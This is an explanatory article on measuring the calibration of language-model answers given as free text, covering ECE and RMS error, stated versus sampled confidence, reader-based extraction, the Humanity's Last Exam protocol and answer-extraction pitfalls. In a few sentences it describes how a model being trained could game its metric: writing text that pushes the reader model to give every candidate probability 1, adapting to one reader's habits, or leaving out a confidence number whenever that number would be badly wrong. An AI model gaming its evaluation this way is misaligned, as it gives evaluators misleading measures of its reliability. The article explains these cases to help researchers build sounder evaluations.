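# Measuring the Calibration of Language Model Answers from Free-Form Text

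## What calibration means when answers are free text

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days when it gave a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for its other percentages. The idea applies to any system that answers questions and attaches probabilities to its answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do this. They learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they answer a question by continuing the text.

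The calibration of free-text answers matters because people act on them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who reads a model's clinical note before choosing a treatment. If the note names one condition without expressing doubt, she has no reason to consider another. Giving the condition a 60% chance would provide that reason, and if the 60% is calibrated, she can use it to weigh the treatments against each other.

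*Confidence* is the probability attached to an answer, and *accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. A model is calibrated if the two match at every level of confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong and we can't check a confidence of 0.8 against it.

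A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of very hard questions correctly and assigns each answer a confidence of 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 90% right but assigns 1.0 to every answer is worse calibrated but far more useful.

### The top answer and the whole distribution

A model usually spreads its probability over several answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Its confidence in Canberra, the top answer, is then 0.6. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate confidence, which concerns one answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all of them. If the other 0.4 were scattered over forty towns at 0.01 each, confidence in Canberra would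 still be 0.6, but the uncertainty would be much greater.

The usual definition of calibration looks only at the top answer:

$$\Pr(\text{top answer is correct} \mid \text{its confidence} = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A stricter definition requires the whole distribution to be calibrated. Among all questions on which the model produces the same set of probabilities, each answer, not only the top one, must be correct as often as its probability implies. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to its three answers on each of 100 questions, and those answers are correct on 60, 10 and 30 questions respectively. The top answer is calibrated, but the second is correct less often than its probability implies and the third more often. A doctor who turned to such a model's second diagnosis after the first failed would be right in only 10 of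 the remaining 40 cases.

Work on free-text answers mostly checks calibration only for the model's top answer, with good reason. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that calibration of the whole distribution is too strong a property to expect in general, and that with many possible answers even estimating it is computationally intractable. A direct check would need many questions on which the model gives nearly the same full list of probabilities, while checking the top answer needs only questions on which that answer's probability is similar.

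### Why a token's probability works for a letter and not for "Paris"

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question this is all that a calibration measurement needs, because the whole answer is a single letter. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs and rescale them to sum to one:

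$$p_k = \frac{P(k)}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)}.$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.54 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.09 to C and 0.09 to D, with the remaining 0.10 on tokens that are not options. The four letters sum to 0.90, so dividing each probability by 0.90 gives a complete distribution over the answers from a single pass through the model, with A at 0.54/0.90 = 0.60.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of lettered multiple-choice questions. They stressed that the model has to see the options before choosing one. Without the options, it could give the same answer as "Washington" or as "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of either wording is not the probability of the answer.

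Free text puts every question in that position. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". The first tokens of the last two are roughly "It" and "The", and a high probability on "The" carries no information about which city follows. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response gives the probability of the full string, but that is still the probability of one wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, work through a case with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The likeliest string has probability 0.5. The likeliest answer has 0.9, because the probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the strings $s$ that express it:

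$$p(c \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid \text{question}).$$

Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time on questions like this one. The model is perfectly calibrated if we use the 0.9 probability it gives to the answer's meaning, but it looks underconfident by 0.4 if we use the 0.5 it gives to the exact string.

Splitting the probability among different wordings of an answer can also change which answer ranks first. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.35, "Paris" 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.25 and "The capital is Paris" 0.10. "Lyon" is the most likely string, even though the three strings that mean Paris add up to 0.65. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and illustrated it with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked to choose between "USA" and "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA"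 the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability.

Adding up the probabilities of every wording of every answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ strings of just five tokens. Hu and colleagues also point out that decoding settings and training on human feedback often skew the token probabilities themselves. Researchers therefore need another way to get a distribution over free-text answers.

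### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Suppose that problem is solved, and each question has yielded a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. Exact confidences such as 0.83 seldom recur often enough to check one by one, so the standard method sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that Guo and colleagues use, is

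$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of questions in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and the average confidence within that bin. In words, it is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size.

Take 100 questions whose answers fall into three bins:

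| Confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10. Over all hundred questions, average confidence is 0.71 and accuracy is 0.65. The difference is only 0.06 because overconfidence in the first bin and underconfidence in the last partly cancel. The ECE prevents this by taking the absolute value of the difference in each bin.

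Because ECE uses absolute values, an ECE of 0.10 doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A *reliability diagram* does show this, by plotting accuracy against confidence with one point per bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In the example, (0.95, 0.75) lies below the diagonal, which means overconfidence; (0.65, 0.65) lies on it; and (0.35, 0.45) lies above it, which means underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the plot does not display how many answers each bin holds. The third point is based on half as many questions as the others, but the plot doesn't show this. Nakkiran and colleagues address this by adding a histogram of the confidences along the bottom.

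A model can have a low ECE without giving useful confidences. If the model had attached 0.65 to all hundred answers, its ECE would be exactly zero, but the confidences would not help a user decide which answers to doubt. Band and colleagues describe this degenerate case and note that its reliability diagram shrinks to a single point.

A similar pattern appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares confidence signals on 842 questions put to small open models. Confidence stated in words had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. The stated confidences did well on ECE mainly because they clustered near the models' average accuracy. Resolution, which measures how far the accuracy of the separate bins spreads around the overall accuracy, was 0.064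 for sampled agreement and 0.032 for stated confidence. In the hundred-question example, resolution is 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.012, and for the model that always gives 0.65 it is zero. ECE is best read alongside a measure like resolution.

Researchers also draw the bins differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width on the confidence scale, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of answers in each. This choice can change the result, and so can the bias from having a limited number of questions.

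### From text to a number

For free text the calculation above is the last and easiest part of the work. The whole measurement runs in this order:

1. Obtain a distribution over answers for each question, treating different wordings of one answer as the same answer.
2. Take the top answer. Its probability is the confidence.
3. Grade the top answer by its meaning against the reference answer, the one the dataset records as correct.
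4. Compare confidence with accuracy over all the questions, by ECE or with a reliability diagram.

The procedure of Nakkiran and colleagues is typical. They draw 50 responses to each question. A second language model reduces each full-sentence response to a short answer, while simple parsing rules extract the answer from one-word or step-by-step responses. On non-mathematical questions, the second model also judges which short answers match. The most common answer is graded, and its share of the 50 responses is the confidence. If 41 responses to the Australian question reduce to "Canberra", the confidence is 0.82, the answer is correct, and the question contributes the pair (0.82, 1). If the most common answer to another question has 23 of the 50 responses and is wrong, that question contributes (0.46, 0).

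The ECE formula uses only these pairs. If the second model fails to recognize that "Canberra, ACT" and "Canberra" match, the confidence may drop from 0.82 to 0.60. If the grader rejects a correct answer because of its wording, the correctness label changes from 1 to 0. A reader can't tell from the final ECE whether the fault lies with the model under study or with the measurement.

### One response read closely, or many responses counted

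There are two main ways to get the distribution in the first step. One is to have a reader, either a person or another model, convert the text of a single response into probabilities. The response might be "I'm about 70% sure it's Canberra, though it could be Sydney". The other is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

A stated confidence is text the model generates about whether its answer is correct, and it need not match how often the model would repeat that answer. A sampled confidence measures how often the model repeats the answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, call the probability that it estimates "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity". A model that always answers "Sydney" has a sampled confidence of 1 even though the answer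 is wrong.

The two routes can also grade different answers. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives the correct answer in 60% of its responses, scatters the rest over various wrong answers, and always states a confidence of 60%. If we read one response per question, about 60 of the 100 answers are right at a confidence of 0.6, so the ECE is close to zero. If we sample many responses per question and grade the most common answer, all 100 are right but the confidence is still 0.6, so the ECE is 0.40. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models without instruction training reasoned step by step through school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak lead over the others.

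Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, measured calibration both ways on four OpenAI models from that year, using short factual questions with a single correct answer. When they asked for a percentage confidence along with the answer, all four models were overconfident, with accuracy well below stated confidence. When they asked each question 100 times and took the most frequent answer, its frequency was roughly equal to its accuracy for o1-preview, the strongest model, so o1-preview was close to calibrated by this measure.

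Studies differ on which route gives the lower error. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, Terranova and colleagues found that next-token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated numbers. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling. They also found a correlation of just 0.086 between raw stated confidence and the other signals they measured, including agreement among samples. The models answered hardly more consistently on questions where they claimed to be sure than on the rest.

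## Reading answers and probabilities from a single response

A short answer such as "I'm about 70% sure it's Canberra, though it could be Sydney" is easy to turn into probabilities. A full paragraph is harder because it may contain several answers, one with a percentage and another with a "probably", among many unrelated claims. Band and colleagues worked out how to measure calibration on text like this, and most of their steps also apply to short answers.

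In their setup, a user asks a model to write about a topic and later faces a specific question $x$ that the response $z$ helps to answer. The reader is a function $f$ that takes both and returns a forecast $f(x, z)$, which is a probability for each possible answer to $x$. For example, a doctor who has read a model's clinical note might assign probability 0.2 to condition A and 0.8 to condition B. The forecast depends on the question as well as the response because the same note can leave the doctor sure of the diagnosis but unsure of the dose.

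Band and colleagues define a model as calibrated when the probability this reader assigns to its top answer matches how often such answers are correct. Another reader may infer different probabilities from the same text, so a model can be calibrated for one reader and overconfident for another.

### Listing the candidates and weighing them

Any string could be an answer to an open question, so a reader can't output a probability for each one. Band and colleagues therefore split reading into two operations. *ExtractAnswers* lists every candidate answer in the response. *ForecastProbs* takes the question, the response, and one candidate at a time, and returns a number from 0 to 1. Any answer not on the list gets a probability of zero. This makes the log score, a common alternative to ECE, useless for evaluation, because it becomes infinitely bad when the correct answer gets zero, which happens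 whenever the response doesn't mention it.

In most of their tests the reader was Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, with a separate prompt for each operation. They also used crowdworkers and, during training, two smaller models that imitated Claude 2's readings at lower cost.

Both Claude 2 and the crowdworkers were told to ignore what they knew about the answer. Otherwise, the ECE would partly measure the reader's own knowledge. If a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "I'm 90% sure it's Sydney", a reader who knows the capital might put 0.95 on Canberra, and the model would get credit for a confident, correct answer it never gave. The instruction also suits the users the measurement is about, who rely on a model because they don't know the answer. A model reader may not follow the instruction, but this could be tested by giving it paragraphs that confidently name a wrong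 answer and checking whether it still reports a confidence near 1 in that answer.

ForecastProbs looks at each candidate separately, so the probabilities may not add up to 1. If a reader gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.5, the total is 1.2. Using 0.7 unchanged overstates the confidence, and dividing it by 1.2 gives 0.58. If the total is below 1, the text may leave some probability for answers it doesn't name, and rescaling would remove that probability.

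The totals matter even more when researchers train a model on the reader's forecasts. Band and colleagues rewarded their model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. On its own, this reward is highest when the reader gives every candidate a probability of 1, so a model could learn to write text that has this effect. They added a penalty for totals other than 1:

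$$\text{reward} = \log f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|\,1 - \sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|,$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, the sum runs over all the candidates, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two candidates have true chances of 0.6 and 0.4. A forecast with those chances earns 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average. A forecast of 1 for both earns ln 1 = 0, minus a penalty of λ × |1 − 2| = λ. With λ = 0.5 the false forecast wins, at −0.5. The paper proves that any λ above 1 makes the true distribution the best forecast, and the training used 5.

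### The "Treasure Island" paragraph

One of their test questions asks for the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*. The model they had trained for calibration wrote a paragraph with these estimates:

| Candidate | Probability in the text |
|---|---|
| *Treasure Island* | 75% |
| *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* | 15% |
| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 5% |
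| another book | 5% |

The top answer is *Treasure Island* with a confidence of 0.75. It is correct, so this question contributes the pair (0.75, 1) to the ECE.

Even here, the reader has to make decisions. "Another book" is too vague to grade. If ExtractAnswers leaves it out, the other three probabilities sum to 0.95, and rescaling them to sum to 1 would raise the confidence in the top answer from 0.75 to 0.79. The model also wrote that it was certain the tale had become beloved by generations of readers, which a careless reader could mistake for certainty about the title.

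Other paragraphs from the same model are harder to read. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. The correct answer is the silencer. Because the Maxim gun is a machine gun, a reader might merge those two answers, which would raise the confidence in the wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.75. When asked what type of creature a tanager is, the model wrote "I believe a tanager is a type of bird", with no number. One reader might take this as 0.75 and another as 1. In the question-answering tests, Band and colleagues left the interpretation of such phrases to Claude 2, because most of the relevant confidence statements were percentages.

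### Text that expresses no confidence

A lot of model text contains no statement of confidence. On the apple-barrel question, a model that the same researchers had trained only for factual accuracy named *Treasure Island* and then described the plot without expressing any doubt. For models not trained or instructed to express doubt, the researchers take the first answer in the paragraph and set its confidence to 1. They also assign a confidence of 1 to paragraphs with no answer, which they count as wrong.

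Every answer then falls into a single bin with a confidence of 1, and the formula for the ECE reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = |\text{accuracy} - 1| = 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

The rule assumes that people take a plain statement as certain. Band and colleagues support this with a correlation of 0.993, over more than 1,000 samples, between the fixed value of 1 and the confidence that crowdworkers read in the factual model's paragraphs. An ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined, so this figure is best taken as a sign that the crowdworkers nearly always answered 1. With human readers, the factual model also had an ECE of 0.404 at an accuracy of 59.6%, which is exactly what a confidence of 1 on every answer would give.

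Under this rule, the ECE of a model that never hedges equals its error rate, so a model that is right 98% of the time and states no confidence gets an excellent ECE of 0.02. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 had an accuracy of 78.0% and an ECE of 0.220 when it wasn't asked for its confidence. When it was instructed to indicate uncertainty using probabilities, its accuracy was 77.7% and its ECE was 0.212. The instruction improved calibration very little, since a model with the same accuracy that never hedged would have an ECE of 0.223.

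### Results with model and human readers

Band and colleagues mainly compared two models that they built from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They trained the *factual* model by rewarding it for paragraphs that gave the correct answer. For the *calibrated* model, they first sampled eight paragraphs on each topic and had Claude 2 summarize them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. They trained the model to imitate these summaries, then applied the reward described above.

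The test questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), *Jeopardy!* (the quiz show), SciQ (science exams) and BioASQ (biomedicine). Claude 2 turned each question into a request for a paragraph, so the models never answered the question directly.

| Test and reader | Factual: accuracy | Factual: ECE | Calibrated: accuracy | Calibrated: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude 2 | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
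| TriviaQA, crowdworkers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy, Claude 2 | 64.1% | 0.359 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ, Claude 2 | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ, Claude 2 | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |

These models are long outdated, so their results are now of historical interest. On TriviaQA, the ECE fell by more than two thirds at nearly the same accuracy for both kinds of reader. At the time, this was evidence that training could make a model write paragraphs that expressed doubt in about the right places.

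The calibrated model's reliability diagram for TriviaQA is better evidence of this than the drop in ECE, because its confidences cover a wide range and stay near the diagonal. The drop in ECE is not enough by itself, since adding "I'm 63% sure" to each of the factual model's paragraphs would also have brought its ECE close to zero. The training carried over well to *Jeopardy!* and less well to science. On BioASQ, an ECE of 0.342 at 39% accuracy almost certainly means overconfidence, because a model with such low accuracy has little room to be underconfident.

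The human result is also stronger evidence than the larger test with Claude 2. The small models that supplied the reward had learned from Claude 2 how to read responses, and the researchers chose among training checkpoints by the ECE computed from Claude 2's readings. A model could therefore do well by adapting to the way Claude 2 reads. The improvement persisted when crowdworkers read the responses instead.

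### How far the result depends on the reader

Crowdworkers and Claude 2 agreed much less about individual paragraphs. The correlation between their confidence levels was 0.626 for the calibrated model and 0.618 for an earlier version, before the reward training. Crowdworkers agreed better with each other, with correlations of 0.886 and 0.719, although these figures come from only 5% of the samples.

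Several features of the study should have increased agreement between the human and model readings. Band and colleagues used unambiguous test items to select the workers and told them to take the paragraphs literally. They also removed five workers whose agreement with Claude 2 had dropped sharply after the selection tests. Given these steps, and given that many of the confidence statements in the text are percentages, the correlation of about 0.62 is lower than one would expect. The workers could also see the correct answer while they read, which may have influenced the confidence they reported.

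How could the ECE come out at 0.108 with one reader and 0.116 with the other? Averages over many answers can match even when the individual readings do not. Suppose two readers each give a confidence of either 0.6 or 0.8 to the top answer in 400 responses, and always pick the same top answer:

| Reader A | Reader B | Responses | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 100 | 70 |
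| 0.8 | 0.6 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 90 |

Reader A assigns a probability of 0.6 to 200 responses, of which 120 are right, and 0.8 to another 200, of which 160 are right. Reader B has the same totals, so both find perfect calibration, with an ECE of zero. But the two readers disagree on half of the responses, and the correlation between their readings is zero.

Two readers can assign perfectly correlated probabilities to the same answers and still find different ECEs. Suppose answers given with "probably" are right 70% of the time and answers given with "almost certainly" are right 90% of the time. A reader who takes the phrases as 0.7 and 0.9 finds an ECE of zero, while a reader who takes them as 0.6 and 0.8 finds an ECE of 0.10.

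So two readers can report a similar ECE without understanding the text in the same way, and their ECEs can differ even when their readings are highly correlated. Anyone who publishes a figure for long text should name the reader and include its prompt. Comparing two models requires the same reader for both, and even then differences in the models' styles can distort the comparison. If the reader interprets "I believe" as a probability of 0.75, a very accurate model that starts every sentence with "I believe" will look underconfident.

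### Asking for an answer and a percentage

Most of these difficulties disappear if the model has to write its confidence as a number in a fixed place. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions with short or multiple-choice answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to write an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The format follows the one Wei and colleagues used for their short factual questions.

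A second model then does the reading and the grading. It receives the question, the full response and the reference answer, and in a single call it fills in four fields:

1. The final answer extracted from the response, or "None" if there is no exact final answer.
2. An explanation of whether that answer matches the reference answer.
3. A verdict, "yes" or "no". Small numerical differences are allowed, but any ambiguity means "no".
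4. The confidence from the response as a percentage. Here the prompt adds: "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available."

Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, uses OpenAI's o3-mini for this step and restricts its output to a fixed data format so that code can read the fields directly. Calibration error is computed from the third and fourth fields, correctness and confidence. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of evaluation code, includes its own version, *Humanity's Last Exam*, with the same prompt and the same default confidence of 100.

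A single call uses little compute, but the model under test commits to one answer, so there is no distribution over alternatives to examine. The confidence field also misses any doubt the model expresses elsewhere. If the model writes "this is largely a guess" in its explanation and then "Confidence: 90%", the recorded confidence is 90. The number is also a self-report, as Wang and colleagues object, and is often too high.

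The benchmark reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of the ECE. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares with the same weights as before, and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more influence. In the earlier example with three bins and an ECE of 0.10, the RMS error is √(0.4 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.10²) = 0.13.

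Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, applied the protocol to four OpenAI models. They also computed the error that each model would have had if its confidences were random numbers between 0 and 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | RMS error | RMS error with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
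| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

o3 had a much lower RMS error than o1, mainly because it stated lower confidences on a test where nearly every model failed. It did not do significantly better than random numbers, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between its confidence and its accuracy from one bin to the next. The reported RMS error for o1 is 83, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 85 points, and an RMS error over all the answers can't be smaller than that gap. The calculation probably left out some answers or gave them too little weight.

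The way the questions were chosen also affects the result. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at a confidence of 0.6 and gets 600 right. If we keep only the 400 it got wrong, its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 0.6. This selection must account for part of the early models' extreme overconfidence on this benchmark. Later models weren't used to choose the questions, so the effect on them should be weaker.

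A small change to the prompt can affect calibration as much as a change of model. On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, o3 was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 84%, for an RMS error of 24%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence score, it gave no explanation but stopped reporting confidences below 50%. Its error dropped to 9%, with little change in accuracy. The new prompt had little effect on the other three models. A calibration error measured with this protocol therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, just as one measured from a long paragraph depends partly on the reader.

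### When the percentage is missing

Some responses end without a usable percentage, perhaps because the model ignored the format or ran out of space. Defaulting to 100 in these cases applies the confidence-1 rule again. Crowdworkers do take a plain, confident paragraph as certain, but a model that fails to write a number when instructed to has made a formatting error, which is poor evidence that it was sure.

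The effect on the result can be large. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. In 80 responses it states a confidence of 40%, and 24 of those are right. In the other 20 the confidence is unreadable, and 6 of those are right. The error then depends on what we do with the 20:

| Treatment of the missing confidences | ECE | RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave those responses out | 0.10 | 0.10 |
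| Count them as 50% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Count them as 100% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The model's stated confidences are unchanged, but the default of 100 gives the missing fifth a gap of 0.70 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.22. The RMS error more than triples because it squares that gap.

In general, let $u$ be the share of responses with no readable confidence, $a_u$ the accuracy on those responses, and $E$ the ECE of the rest. If none of the stated confidences falls in the same bin as 100%, then

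$$\text{ECE with the default} = (1-u)\,E + u\,(1-a_u).$$

The default raises the ECE whenever the error rate on the unreadable responses is larger than the ECE of the others. This is nearly always true on a hard benchmark, but the increase is far larger for a model that states low confidence than for one that always states high confidence. If the model in the example had stated 90% instead of 40%, its ECE would have risen only from 0.60 to 0.62. On an easy test, the default can lower the ECE. A model that is right 95% of the time but states 80% has an ECE of 0.15, and if a fifth of its confidences were unreadable, the default would reduce this to 0.13.

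If missing confidences were dropped from the calculation, a model could improve its score by leaving out the number whenever its stated confidence would have been badly wrong. The default of counting them as 100% removes most of that advantage on hard questions, but the published error then mixes overconfidence with failure to follow the format. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, which has updates up to September 2026, the second and third entries have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. A model with 46.4% accuracy and a confidence of 100% on every answer would have an error of about 54%. The third entry's error is close to that, but without a count of the missing percentages we can't tell how much of it comes from confidences that the model actually stated.

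Repeated runs can hide the default further. Until December 2025, the *Humanity's Last Exam* code in Inspect Evals stored the confidence where the software did not combine it across runs. An update moved it next to the verdict, so the code can now calculate the calibration error over several runs. If the software averages the runs, a question with two stated confidences of 40% and one missing value counted as 100% gets (40 + 40 + 100)/3 = 60%. That looks like an ordinary stated confidence, although the model never gave it. Evaluators can avoid this by marking missing values before combining the runs, and by reporting how many there are and the calibration error with and without them.

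## Extracting the final answer from each response

When a response commits to one answer, we only need that answer in a short, standard form, the *canonical answer*. For example, "The capital is Canberra, of course" becomes "canberra". We don't need a reader to weigh several candidates, as ExtractAnswers and ForecastProbs do. We extract the canonical answer once per question for stated confidence and once per sample for sampled confidence.

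The same extraction error can make a model look overconfident if we use the confidence it states, and underconfident if we use the agreement among its sampled answers. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 80%, and an extractor garbles one response in ten at random. If the model states 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 right, the extractor garbles 8 of the right answers. Measured accuracy drops to 72%, so the model looks overconfident by 0.08. If we use agreement instead, and 80% of the samples for each question agree, the extractor lowers that share to 72%. The most common answer stays the same and is still right 80% of the time, so the model looks underconfident by 0.08.

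### Markers and patterns

The easiest method is to tell the model where to put its answer. For step-by-step mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues prompt the model to write its reasoning, then the words "My answer is:", a short answer and an end marker. Code then finds those words with a regular expression (a formal description of a text pattern) and copies what follows.

Models often leave out the marker, so most extractors have fallback rules. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) lists four, in this order:

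1. the number after four hash signs, as in the dataset's own solutions;
2. the number inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`;
3. the number after "the answer is";
4. the last number in the response.

These rules left under 0.1% of the responses without an extracted answer. That figure doesn't measure how often the extracted number was the model's answer, because the fourth rule accepts the last number in any response.

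Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the choice of rule matters. He generated responses to 1,319 GSM8K questions with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and scored the same responses with three extractors. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy, and requiring a number after the hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for answer-like phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, probably because equals signs also come before intermediate results. If the model had stated 90% confidence on every question, its ECE would have been 0.004 with the last-number rule and 0.35 with the loose one.

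### Normalizing the extracted string

The extracted text still varies in spelling and format. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) uses typical cleaning steps, removing stray colons, periods, slashes and spaces and, for some datasets, units. Removing units lets "5 km" match a reference answer of "5", but it also makes "5 km" and "5 m" identical.

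Nakkiran and colleagues convert answers to lower case, remove spaces, and apply the LaTeX normalization from Minerva, a Google mathematics model from 2022. The normalization turns different ways of typing a formula, such as `\frac14` and `\frac{1}{4}`, into one string. It does no arithmetic, and their pipeline compares mathematical answers directly after this step, so 0.25 and `\frac{1}{4}` count as different answers. If 30 of 50 responses gave 0.25 and the other 20 gave the fraction, the confidence would be 0.6 when it should be 1. Software that parses the formulas, such as Math-Verify or SymPy, can avoid this. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses both.

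Number formats also differ between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a public extractor for multilingual mathematics that treats every period as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A German response of "2.000", meaning two thousand, would become 2.

### A model that returns only the core answer

Patterns work poorly on full sentences, because the answer can be anywhere in them. The second model that Nakkiran and colleagues use for such responses is Qwen3-14B, another open model, and its prompt asks for only the core answer. Most of the rules in their general prompt stop two wordings of one answer from counting as two answers, but several of them can also change what the answer means:

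| Rule | What it prevents | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the core answer | "It's Paris" and "Paris" count as two answers | "At least 12" becomes "12" |
| Expand abbreviations | "USA" and "United States of America" count as two answers | "MS" in a medical answer may be multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis |
| Write numbers as digits | "Eight" and "8" count as two answers | The film title "Seven" becomes "7" |
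| Write full dates as year-month-day | "August 1, 1990" and "1 August 1990" count as two answers | "03/04/1990" may be March 4 or April 3 |
| Keep only the most precise part of a place name | "Seattle, Washington" and "Seattle" count as two answers | "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" both become "Portland" |
| Never alter the meaning, even if the answer is wrong | The extractor corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra" | A misspelled name may remain a separate answer |
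| If the response doesn't address the question, return it unchanged | The extractor invents an answer | Each differently worded refusal becomes a separate answer |

The place rule can cause the largest errors. Suppose the model answers "Portland, Oregon" in 30 of 50 responses and "Portland, Maine" in the other 20. Its confidence should be 0.6, but extraction shortens all 50 answers to "Portland", which raises the confidence to 1. The grader also can't tell which city the model meant.

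The ban on corrections matters because the extractor may be more accurate than the model under test. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" in 30 of 50 responses and "Canberra" in the other 20. If the extractor changes six of the "Sydney" answers to "Canberra", "Canberra" becomes the most common answer, by 26 to 24. The evaluation then records a correct answer at a confidence of 0.52 instead of a wrong one at 0.60.

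The prompt also forbids the extractor from inferring missing information, so it leaves partial dates such as "2003" or "July, 2000" as written. If a question asks for a year, the extractor may convert "August 1, 1990" in one response to "1990-08-01" but leave "1990" unchanged in another, although both give the right year.

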